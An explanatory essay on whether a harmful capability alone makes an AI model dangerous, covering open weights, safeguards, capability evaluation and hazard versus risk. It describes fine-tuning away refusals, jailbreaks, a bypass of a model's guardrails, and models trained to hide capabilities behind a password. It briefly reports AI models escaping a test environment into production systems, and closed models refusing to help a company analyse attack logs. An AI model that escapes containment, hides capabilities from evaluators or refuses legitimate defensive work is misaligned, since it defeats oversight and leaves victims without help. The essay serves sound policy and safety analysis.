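# Whether a Harmful Capability Alone Makes a General-Purpose AI Model Dangerous, and Why It Matters How Hard the Capability Is to Remove

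## The question and the background it needs

A general-purpose AI model is one trained to do a wide range of tasks. Some of these models have knowledge or skills that would help a person cause mass harm, even if nobody has used them that way and they normally refuse such requests. People disagree about whether that ability alone makes a model dangerous. In July 2026, a closely related dispute reached the US government.

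On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a new model, Kimi K3, and promised to let anyone download it by July 27 (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Four days later, *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that US officials were considering restricting downloadable Chinese models, possibly banning them. On July 24 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed an open letter defending downloadable models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Google and OpenAI added their names over the weekend, but Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did not sign. On July 27 Anthropic published a statement in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models.

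### Weights, and who holds them

Moonshot let people download the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A general-purpose model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of small, connected calculating units. Each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, developers feed the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. After billions or trillions of examples, the network can produce fluent text or working code. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Engineers didn't set them by hand, and the file doesn't label them by subject, so nobody can find and delete a section marked "virology".

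Most of this happens in pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning comes afterwards and is the same kind of process on a much smaller scale. Someone trains the network further on a chosen set of examples, which adjusts its numbers a little more. A hospital, for instance, might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can fine-tune a model for any purpose.

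Developers differ in how much access they give outsiders. Some let nobody outside the company use the model. More commonly, people use it through an app or send it requests from their own software through an interface called an API. Some companies also let customers fine-tune the model through the API. All of this is closed access, because the weights stay on machines the developer controls. Access is open when anyone can download the weights. People often call such models "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact because most developers keep the training code and data to themselves. Moonshot put K3's weights on the hosting site Hugging Face. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the licence lets people modify the model, fine-tune it and run it themselves.

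Someone who can download a model may not be able to run it. Moonshot recommends a cluster of 64 or more accelerators (the chips that do the calculating) for K3, which few people own, though a company or a determined group can rent one. Once weights are released, they are beyond the original developer's control, as even the companies behind the July letter grant. A hosting site can take down its copy, but people who have already downloaded the weights keep theirs. Closed weights can also get out through theft or a leak, although Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025.

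### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Refusal training is the most familiar safeguard inside the weights. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers and on people's ratings of its answers until it declines requests for help with, say, a nerve agent. They also collect tricks that get past the refusals and train the model against those. Because this training changes the weights, anyone who has the weights file also has the refusals, but they can remove them by fine-tuning the model further on examples of compliance.

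Other safeguards operate outside the model, in the software and the business that give customers access to it. Filters are separate programs, often AI models themselves, that read requests and answers and block some of them. Monitoring means keeping records of use and looking for signs of misuse, including patterns that don't show in any single request. Account checks establish who a customer is before the company offers more access. These safeguards work only when people use the model through a provider that applies them.

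Two releases in June 2026 show how much can depend on this outer layer. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both were the same underlying model. When Fable's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters for the approved Mythos users. It also began to keep all traffic for 30 days to help it catch attacks that run across many requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists now apply for the advanced capabilities through separate verification programmes.

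The outer layer of safeguards can fail. Before launch, an outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal way past Fable's filters. Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's guardrails to the cyber capabilities underneath, and that the US government temporarily imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic still held the weights, so it was able to suspend access to both models and later restore it.

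A company that hosts K3 can put filters in front of its own copy, but because the weights are open, anyone else with a copy can run it without them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found limited research on safety tools made for open-weight models and set out 16 unsolved technical problems. Some of these concern training data, since a developer can also leave hazardous material out of the data before training the model.

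### Dual use

A capability is dual-use when it can be used for both good and harm. Much of biology and computer security is dual-use. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on a step in the design of adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. It outperformed sophisticated models built for protein tasks, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for this task. Anthropic sees the result as promising for medicine but also as a warning, since the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

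Dual use makes filters imprecise, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may type nearly the same words, and a filter can use only the request and perhaps some of the customer's history to tell them apart. Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, including harmless ones, and said it hoped to narrow the filter later.

The blocked user can even be the victim of an attack. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, but they refused on security grounds, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The company then turned to open models that it could run itself.

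### Two questions and a ladder of responses

Two questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether a harmful capability alone justifies treating a model as dangerous when nobody has misused it. The second is whether it matters how hard the capability is to remove.

Suppose a developer could delete a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens in an afternoon without harming its other abilities. Leaving that knowledge in would look careless, however dangerous one thinks the model is. It would look less careless if nobody knew how to delete the knowledge without ruining the model's grasp of ordinary biology, but the model would be just as capable. Whether the model is dangerous and whether its developer was careless are therefore separate questions. Deletion may also not be permanent, because someone who has the model's weights may be able to train the capability back in.

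"Treating a model as dangerous" needs breaking up too, because it covers responses of very different weight. Roughly from the mildest to the most severe, they are:

- Testing: someone measures what the model can do, ideally before release. Amodei wants this to be mandatory for capable models, open or closed.
- Disclosure: the developer has to make the findings known. Anthropic backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the results.
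- Safeguards: the developer may offer the model, but with refusal training, filters or monitoring in place.
- Restricted access: only approved people get the capability, as with Mythos 5.
- Withholding the weights: the developer may sell the use of the model to anyone, but does not publish the file.
- Liability: someone has to pay if harm follows. The White House once considered an order under which US companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.
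- Prohibition: nobody may supply the model, or nobody may use it.

The order is debatable, since a small company might prefer a rule against publishing weights to unlimited liability for what strangers do with them. Responses can also be combined. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models, including Chinese ones, and making market access depend on passing, which in effect bans only the models that fail.

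A reason that justifies one response to a model may not justify a stronger one. Suspicion is enough to justify a test, which can show whether the suspicion is right. Withholding the weights requires thinking that publishing them would give the capability to people who could not easily get it elsewhere, and that this outweighs what everyone else would lose if the weights were withheld. A ban has to reach the people who would do the harm, and it may not. Amodei thinks that open weights potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones, but he considers a ban on their use by US businesses beside the point, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Similarly, Stout (2026) points out in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, restricts exports to that developer but does not stop an American from downloading its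 published model.

Some reasons for a severe response have little to do with dangerous capabilities. On July 22 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's outputs. Within hours the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions. If the accusation is true, it may be a good reason for sanctions, and it would be an equally good reason if K3 had no biology capabilities.

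The ladder also makes the July dispute easier to understand. The companies that signed the letter opposed prohibition, and Amodei says he does too. They disagree about whether wide access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers, which also matters for several of the milder rungs. The administration backed off from sanctions and bans for now, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The White House then left open models out of its AI framework, which relies on voluntary cooperation with developers and is described in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

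### Three invented models

Real models differ in too many ways at once to make clean test cases, so it helps to invent three that are equally good at ordinary biology. Each can explain how a virus enters a cell, plan a routine experiment and find the mistake in a student's protocol.

Model A could also help someone troubleshoot work on a dangerous pathogen. Its developer keeps the weights private and serves the model with refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks. Model B has the same capability and refusal training, but its weights are open. Model C also has open weights, but its developer trained it without the hazardous material, so it never acquired the knowledge of such work that Models A and B have.

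Models A and B have the same capability but differ in who controls it, while Models B and C offer the same access but differ in capability. If a harmful capability is enough to make a model dangerous, then Model A is dangerous despite its filters. If only use and intent matter, then we have to treat Models B and C alike until someone misuses one of them or sets out to.

Model A has a fairly close counterpart in Fable 5. Model C is the most idealised of the three. It is described as being no worse at ordinary biology even though its developer left out the hazardous material. A real developer may or may not manage that. The description also applies to the model as released, and people who download it can fine-tune it on anything, including the material its developer left out.

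The three models are hard to tell apart by their responses. If a person plainly asks each one for help with the pathogen, probably none will give a useful answer. Models A and B will refuse, and Model C may refuse or give a vague or wrong answer. A tester has to get past the refusals to find out which models could have helped.

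## What it means for a model to have a capability

If a tester has to get past refusals to find out what a model could have done, there must be some fact about what it could have done. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin borrow an account of that fact from older work on human abilities. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to avoid claiming that a language model wants or intends anything, and they devote much of the paper to replacing the word with something a tester can check.

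### Luck, dark rooms and memorised answers

Harding and Sharadin argue that having a capability requires some reliability. They consider it too crude to ask a model one question under one set of conditions and count a right answer as ability and a wrong one as its absence. In their running example, Kevin may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries, and testing him on one vase proves little because he may guess right. They also imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every fragment of text at random. It could answer a biology question correctly by chance, but nobody would call it capable of biology. How much reliability is enough depends on the capability. They allow that for some harmful capabilities, a single situation in which the model produces the harm may be cause for concern.

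Kevin may also fail because the room is dark. He still has the skill, so the account must distinguish competence from performance. A model's performance also depends heavily on conditions. Its scores rise when the prompt includes a few worked examples, and "jailbreak" prompts, which get around refusal training, produce answers to questions that the model otherwise refuses. If a jailbreak gets a model to answer a chemistry question, it seems more natural to say that the model already had the capability than that the prompt gave it one temporarily.

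Their last requirement is that success must not be a coincidence. If Kevin has seen all the test vases before and remembers their labels, a perfect score shows that he can recognise vases, not that he can detect forgeries. Researchers testing GPT-4 on cause and effect found that it had largely memorised the data set they used. An older model, BERT, did well on a test of logical inference largely by using rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples that researchers wrote to defeat those rules.

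But memorisation may be enough to enable harm. Kevin could earn a living at an auction house that sold only vases he had seen before, so he would have the ability in that setting. Similarly, a model that had only memorised one dangerous protocol would lack general troubleshooting skill, but it would still be useful to someone who wanted exactly that protocol.

### Making "trying" precise

AI researchers mostly work with what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, on which a model can do X if it reliably does X in some set of background conditions. This analysis correctly handles lucky successes and failures caused by bad conditions, such as a dark room. But it counts some coincidental successes as capabilities, because the prompt is one of the background conditions and can contain the answer. If someone tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34, the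 model gives the right answer. With a prompt like this for every sum, the model would be reliably right without doing any addition. By the same standard, a model that knew no virology could "design" a virus by copying a design from the prompt.

Their own definition adds a condition. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at doing X. To check what an output is directed at, a tester changes the input and sees whether the output changes if and only if the difference matters to the task. A model that is adding will give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, but the same answer when "23 + 34" becomes "the sum of 23 and 34". The model told to output 57 will keep producing 57 when the numbers change. An output can pass this check and still be wrong, since a model can "try"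 to add and fail.

In a full evaluation, the tester asks many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the check, and scores the rest. Refusals fail because "I can't help with that" stays the same whichever step of an experiment the question is about. If Model A refuses 95 of 100 questions about the pathogen and answers the other five correctly, it scores 100% rather than 5%, because only the five attempts count. Five attempts are weak evidence, though, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

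They admit that the check looks only at behaviour, so it can't separate two skills that would produce the same outputs under all conditions. It also requires the tester to make an irrelevant change to the input, and in translation any change may matter. In such cases researchers may have to examine the model's internal workings.

### Where the model ends

The definition depends on what belongs to the model and what belongs to its conditions. A language model has at its core a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that could come next. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with this function, which the weights and the network's design determine. They count everything else as conditions, including the rule for picking a token from the scores, the hidden instructions that a company inserts before the user's first message, and the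 filters. They regard this division as largely a convention, but think it is natural because evaluators hold the function fixed while they vary the conditions from test to test.

Models A and B therefore have the same capability. A's developer can switch off the filters and use whatever prompts work best, and under those conditions A would succeed as often as B. Outsiders can't create those conditions, but under the definition the conditions only have to exist. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model behind different filters, so by the same reasoning they have the same capabilities.

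Harding and Sharadin also recognize a "deployment-specific" ability, which may be what some people mean by a capability. A model behind a perfect filter lacks this ability but keeps its general one, and the service as a whole can't do the harmful thing. One could instead call the whole service the model. The facts would be the same, but theft and publication would be awkward to discuss, because the weights can be stolen or published without the filters.

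What a model can do also differs from what a user can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with the help of a model that couldn't create any by itself. Conversely, Model A may be able to troubleshoot pathogen work but be no help to a particular user, because a filter blocks the answer or the user has no laboratory.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, define dangerous capability as a model's ability to help an adversary with ordinary API access progress toward misuse. They separately measure what the model knows, how well its defences hold over a long conversation, and how usable its output is once it complies. Among the 12 commercial models they tested on chemistry and biology, some had comparable knowledge but differed markedly in defence. A better filter lowers a model's dangerous capability under their definition, but not under Harding and Sharadin's.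 Both are worth measuring, but they diverge when a developer publishes Model A's weights, which changes what users can do with the model but not what the model can do.

### Finks and masks

Philosophers studying dispositions such as fragility dealt with unexercised abilities long before language models existed. A glass can be fragile for a century without breaking. The obvious explanation is the simple conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes along with its problems. On this analysis, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. So the glass is fragile if it would break when struck.

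The philosopher C. B. Martin refuted this with an electrical device. A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. If a device attached to the wire senses a conductor coming and makes the wire dead, the wire is live now but wouldn't conduct if touched. Martin called such a device a fink. Lewis (1997) pointed out in *Finkish Dispositions* that a fast circuit breaker would work as a fink. He added the example of a sorcerer who watches over a favourite glass, ready to cast a spell that makes it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it.

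A mask leaves a disposition in place but prevents its usual effect, whereas a fink removes the disposition before it can act. For example, packing material protects a glass from a blow, but the glass is still fragile. An antidote similarly stops a poison from doing harm without making the poison itself less toxic.

Lewis repaired the analysis to deal with finks. On his version, a fragile glass has some intrinsic property, meaning a property of the glass itself, such as its molecular structure. If something struck the glass and the glass kept that property for long enough, the blow and the property would together cause it to break. The sorcerer's glass meets this condition, but the packed glass doesn't, because it keeps its structure throughout and still survives. Lewis thought this might be only a matter of how we specify the disposition, since we can write the exception into the stimulus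 and say that a poison is disposed to kill if someone takes it without the antidote.

Manley and Wasserman, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, instead call a glass fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the situations in which something strikes it. This allows for degrees of fragility, but it requires some way of comparing infinite sets of possible situations.

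Lewis's example of a styrofoam dish is a counterpart to the model that outputs 57. Whenever someone strikes the dish, a man who hates styrofoam hears the noise and tears the dish apart. Most people would hesitate to call the dish fragile, since it breaks in the wrong way.

A filter on a model's output closely resembles packing. The model produces the answer and the filter stops it from reaching anyone, which is why Harding and Sharadin describe a perfect filter as masking the general ability. A filter that diverts the question to a weaker model, as Fable's does, is more like catching the hammer, because the stronger model never answers the question. In both cases, someone can remove the filter without changing the model.

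### Can a mask be part of the thing it masks?

Refusal training is harder to classify because it changes the weights. If it masks a capability, the mask is intrinsic to the model, and philosophers dispute whether intrinsic masks exist.

Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, argues that an object doesn't have a disposition that its own internal state blocks. If the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance, so that the glass itself turns rubbery when struck, Handfield doubts that it is fragile and suggests that it has "a rather odd form of non-fragility". On this view, calling something fragile describes its whole internal state, including any internal protection. Another philosopher, Sungho Choi, warns that intrinsic masks would lead to absurd results. Aluminium would be disposed to rust, with its protective layer of oxide as the mask, and healthy birds would be disposed to fall out of the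 sky. If Handfield and Choi are right, Model A has no hidden disposition to help with the pathogen when someone plainly asks, and anyone who fine-tunes the refusals away gives it a new disposition.

*Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle 2015) retells a childhood memory that Clarke uses to defend intrinsic masks. In a game of American football, Clarke broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. Clarke thinks he was able to score, but his own tendency to drop the ball got in the way. Lewis also accepted that one object can have two opposite dispositions at once, each resting on a different internal property. On this view, Model A is disposed both to help and to refuse, though it usually refuses, and fine-tuning uncovers a disposition to help that it already had.

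Kittle proposes a middle position. The phrase "disposed to break when dropped" picks out a disposition only once someone specifies the circumstances. A metallurgist who tests metal rods at 10 to 20 kelvin may correctly say that a rod is disposed to break when dropped, and correctly say the opposite about the same rod in a kitchen. Dispositions also vary in strength. A man can be irascible even if he loses his temper only half the times he is provoked. Ascribing two opposed dispositions to one object is absurd only if both are strong and the circumstances are the same. This rules out the falling bird but allows the boy who sometimes scores and sometimes drops the ball.

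Kittle's approach works well for a model whose refusals sometimes fail. Model A is strongly disposed to refuse a plain request, so it can't also be strongly disposed to grant one, but it can still be disposed to comply with a jailbreak. We can describe both dispositions without settling the general dispute.

Harding and Sharadin avoid much of the dispute because their conditional is about what happens when the model tries to do something, not when a person asks it to. They argue that refusal training makes the model try less often but, for most capabilities, doesn't affect what happens when it does try. They would measure how often it tries separately, as a propensity. Their evidence is that refusal training usually changes the weights little compared with earlier training, and that further fine-tuning or a suitable prompt can defeat it.

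They see a difficulty in an imaginary case where the training works perfectly and no prompt ever gets the model to try. We would want to say that the training had removed the ability, but it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. One possible amendment requires that some course of action leading to success be practically available to the model. They would measure this by the probability the model assigns to the relevant outputs. A model with perfect refusals assigns those outputs almost no probability, so under this amendment it lacks the ability.

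Even if an open-weight model refuses harmful requests under every prompt, that is little reassurance, because an afternoon of fine-tuning might remove the refusals and produce a model that has the ability. Whether the original model "had" it then matters less than how much work the fine-tuning took.

### Latent or newly taught

Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model, and they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and training from scratch. So a capability that appears only after fine-tuning strictly belongs to the new model. But they add that if the fine-tuning took very little computing compared with the original training, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the capability.

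Testing a model before fine-tuning may not show whether it has a capability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a latent capability and a model with none can get identical scores at that stage. They propose measuring how much usable information fine-tuning adds.

Their measure works as follows. Take the training examples in order. Before the model learns from each one, note the probability it gives to the right answer and convert this into a cost in bits: one bit for a probability of a half, two bits for a quarter, and so on. Add up the costs. Then subtract what the same number of fresh examples would cost the finished model:

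*Excess description length = total cost of the training answers, each taken just before the model learns from it − (number of examples × the finished model's average cost on fresh examples)*

A hypothetical example illustrates how this separates the two cases. Two models each train on 100 questions with four options. Both start by guessing, at 2 bits a question, and finish at 0.1 bits. The first model reaches 0.1 after two examples, so its total is 4 + 9.8 = 13.8 bits. Subtracting 10 bits, the total for 100 questions at the final rate, leaves 3.8. The second improves steadily across all 100 examples, at an average of 1.05 bits, so its total is 105 and the remainder is 95. The second model therefore took in 25 times as much information. The first probably had the skill already and needed only to learn which skill the task called for.

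Donoway and colleagues caution that part of an early improvement may come from learning the format of the answers, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. The result also depends on the training method. Improvement follows a different pattern when a skill is made up of many separate pieces. If each example illustrates one of *n* concepts at random, the model needs roughly *n* log *n* examples to meet them all, and each example helps more as the model nears that number.

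Experiments support the distinction. In *Bits That Count*, drawing out an existing capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

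Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, use another measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. The program can include a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so all of these count in the same units. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that works puts an upper limit on it. Their tasks covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, and on some of them a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pre-trained typically took megabytes or gigabytes. They found no principled cutoff between short and long programs.

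In their terms, the information a model contains about a task is the length of the shortest program that can do the task without the model, minus the length of the shortest one that can do it with the model. A single hazardous protocol might fit into a few kilobytes, so a short program could include the text, and the model would contribute almost nothing. Presumably no short program can troubleshoot unfamiliar experiments without a model, so if a short one can do so with a model's help, most of the skill is in the model.

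This suggests that latency is a matter of degree. A skill was latent to the extent that bringing it out took little new data and effort, compared with the part of the original training needed to teach it. Using all of pre-training as the baseline would make nearly every skill count as latent, because nearly any fine-tuning is tiny by comparison. The content of the new data also matters. If a model shows skill in virology after fine-tuning on a few hundred helpful answers about cooking, it must have learned the virology earlier.

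Suppose someone downloads Model C and fine-tunes it until it can troubleshoot work on the pathogen. If a few harmless examples are enough, the skill was latent, and the model had learned from ordinary biology what the developer tried to leave out. If the model needs most of the missing literature and improves only gradually as it trains on it, the fine-tuning taught it the skill. The model could also plausibly need some of the missing papers, but far fewer than a model with no biology would. In that case Model C already had part of the skill, which a yes-or-no result would fail to record.

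The same person could instead paste the missing papers into the prompt without changing the weights. Harding and Sharadin treat a prompt as a background condition, so their definition seems to imply that if Model C succeeded with the papers in its prompt, it had the capability all along. That standard is too generous, but counting the length of the prompt, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues do, corrects for it.

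### Testing a version without refusals

Evaluators get around refusals by testing a version of the model that does not refuse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls this the pre-mitigation model. Ideally, testing it reveals everything the model can do. The post-mitigation model has refusal training or filters in place and is usually the one that customers use. Developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so a version without refusals may never have existed. In that case, they have to make a "helpful-only" model to test.

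A pre-mitigation test estimates what capabilities an adversary could get through a jailbreak, a poorly policed fine-tuning service or stolen weights, while a post-mitigation test estimates how well the safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues argue that release decisions require both tests. A model with dangerous capabilities and strong refusals, like Model A, may be fit for restricted use through an API, but its developer should not release the weights. A model with weak refusals and no dangerous capabilities may be safe to release, though the same weak refusals could be dangerous in a more capable successor.

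A survey in early 2025 found that developers' testing and reporting practices varied. OpenAI's report on its o1 model compared the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version to test for weapons-related capabilities but didn't say how often it still refused, and Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the post-mitigation model. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no detailed results for either version.

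Removing a model's refusals doesn't guarantee that a tester will find all its capabilities. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. They tested the available techniques for doing this on models trained to hide capabilities unless given a password. Finding a capability is therefore stronger evidence that a model has it than failing to find it is that the model lacks it.

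Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common methods of eliciting a capability: prompting a helpful-only model and fine-tuning a model for the dangerous task. Prompting may be enough to reveal what Models A and B can do, but a helpful-only version of Model C might answer willingly and still be wrong. To learn what a determined downloader could get Model C to do, the tester would have to fine-tune it on the kind of material its developer left out, then work out how much of any success came from that material.

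## Whether danger lies in the model or in its setting

"Dangerous" can describe what something could do to someone, or how likely it is to cause harm as things stand. A sign reading "Danger: high voltage" on the fence of an electrical substation is true in the first sense, even if the fence is sound and the equipment has never hurt anyone. People who call a road dangerous usually mean the second, that drivers are likely to crash on it. If testers establish that Models A and B can both troubleshoot work on a dangerous pathogen, the two could still differ in how likely they are to cause harm.

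### Hazard and risk

People who study accidents have separate words for these. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm. Exposure is the extent to which a hazard can reach people, property or systems, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage when it does. The three combine into risk:

*Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability*

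"Hazard" here covers both how severe and how common the source of harm is. The multiplication signs indicate only that the factors interact, so the equation isn't meant for calculating a number. A chemical plant can reduce hazard by switching to less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. In a longer version, Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide by the ability to cope, meaning how well people can recover afterwards.

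Models A and B can give equally harmful help. A's filters and account checks reduce exposure by limiting how many people can get that help, while publishing B's weights increases exposure. Vaccines reduce vulnerability whichever model an attacker uses. Model C's developer worked on the hazard itself by leaving the material out. Refusal training is harder to classify. Hendrycks and Mazeika count this sort of work as reducing the hazard, but that seems generous for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away.

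"Model A is dangerous" can therefore be true as a claim about hazard but false as a claim about risk, so two people who agree on every fact about Model A can still disagree about whether it is dangerous. The distinction also matters for policy, because deciding whether to prohibit a model requires some estimate of the risk, not just evidence of a hazard.

### Keys, cities and ceilings

One might think that only the hazard belongs to the model, and that the risk is a fact about the world around it. Philosophers have had much the same dispute about dispositions. A thing's intrinsic properties depend only on the thing itself, so a perfect duplicate would share them. Being a brother is extrinsic, because a man would not be one if his only sibling had never existed. Lewis and several others held that all dispositions are intrinsic.

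Jennifer McKitrick disagreed in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003), arguing that two identical objects can differ in a disposition because their surroundings differ. She listed four marks of a disposition: a characteristic result, circumstances that typically bring the result about, an "if... then" statement that is typically true of things that have the disposition, and a name such as "the disposition to do X". A key's power to open a certain door has all four, but the key loses that power if someone changes the lock, even though the key itself stays exactly the same. McKitrick also gives the example of a city that enemy aircraft could destroy. If its government installs a defence system outside the city that shoots down every hostile plane, the city is no longer vulnerable to air attack, although nothing in the city itself has changed.

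Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, replies that the key keeps its power to open the door. It would still open the door if someone put the old lock back, and everyone agrees that a thing can have a disposition that never shows. The power comes from the key's shape and solidity, which don't depend on the door. Park also argues that extrinsic dispositions don't help explain why objects interact as they do, so we should do without them by Ockham's razor, the principle of not positing more than an explanation needs. A further argument uses an imagined universe that contains only a piece of glass. Most of us would still call the glass fragile, although nothing exists that could strike it.

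Park's point about the lock implies that every key is disposed to open every door, since any key would open any door if someone fitted a matching lock. Park's argument about the city is no better. Park says that the city *would be* vulnerable if someone destroyed the defence system, and so seems to concede that it isn't vulnerable now. It seems more sensible to say that the key has an intrinsic power to turn locks of a certain shape and an extrinsic power to open this particular door.

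A model's capability is like the key's shape. Imagine a model whose only harmful skill is exploiting one flaw in a widely used program. Once everyone has installed a patch, the unchanged model endangers nobody, but it still has the skill, since it would succeed against an old copy of the program. The lonely universe also works less well for danger than for fragility. A copy of Model B on a drive in an otherwise empty universe would keep its capability but have nobody to endanger.

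Donato and Barton (2025) draw a similar division in *An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology*, which concerns a shared set of categories for databases. In their example, Paul walks under an unstable ceiling. The instability is a disposition, because it can disappear only if the ceiling physically changes. The risk to Paul disappears as soon as he leaves the room, so they classify it as a role, a property that a thing has because of circumstances it need not have been in. On a rival view, the risk is the instability itself, which counts as a risk only while somebody would mind the collapse. Donato and Barton grant that the dispute is largely about whether the word "risk" should name the disposition or the role.

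On both views, whether the ceiling is a risk depends partly on things outside it, but not on what Paul knows. An unstable ceiling is a risk to him even if he has no idea it might fall, just as a model can pose a risk that nobody has tested for. Even if the risk depends on who is in the room, repairing the ceiling may still be the best way to remove that risk.

### What the model cannot see

The best-known argument that AI safety depends on the setting is about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reason roughly as follows:

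1. Whether an output contributes to harm usually depends on its context: who asked for it, why, and what they will do with it.
2. The model doesn't have this context, and someone who means harm can withhold it.
3. A model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones has to grant both or refuse both.
4. Refusing both usually costs too much.

They conclude that changes to the model can prevent only a limited share of misuse, and that most defences have to be somewhere else.

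Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may mention an urgent deadline and ask for a click, as many legitimate emails do. The malicious part is the web page or the attachment, which the model has no access to. So the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences at the point of attack, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They reason similarly about biology. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering.

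Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so premise 1 fails and training a model to refuse makes sense. They originally listed nonconsensual intimate images too, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person pictured consented, so it could refuse such images only by refusing all intimate images. They added that many developers consider this blanket refusal worthwhile, whereas refusing to write emails at all would be hard to justify.

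The correction in the footnote changes how the argument works. Intimate images satisfy the first three premises and fail only the fourth. The argument therefore depends on how much harmless use a blanket refusal would sacrifice and how bad the harm is, and the answer may differ from one subject to the next. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that a blanket refusal in biology would sacrifice nearly the whole field. Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 suggests that the loss can be smaller. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. These blocks come from filters rather than from the weights, but a filter also has little information beyond the request. The restriction still hinders virologists, and parts of a dangerous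 project will still look like ordinary biology.

Premise 2 has weakened a little since March 2024, because models now carry out long tasks as agents. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has most of the context that a chatbot lacked. But a careful attacker can still divide the job among several sessions or models.

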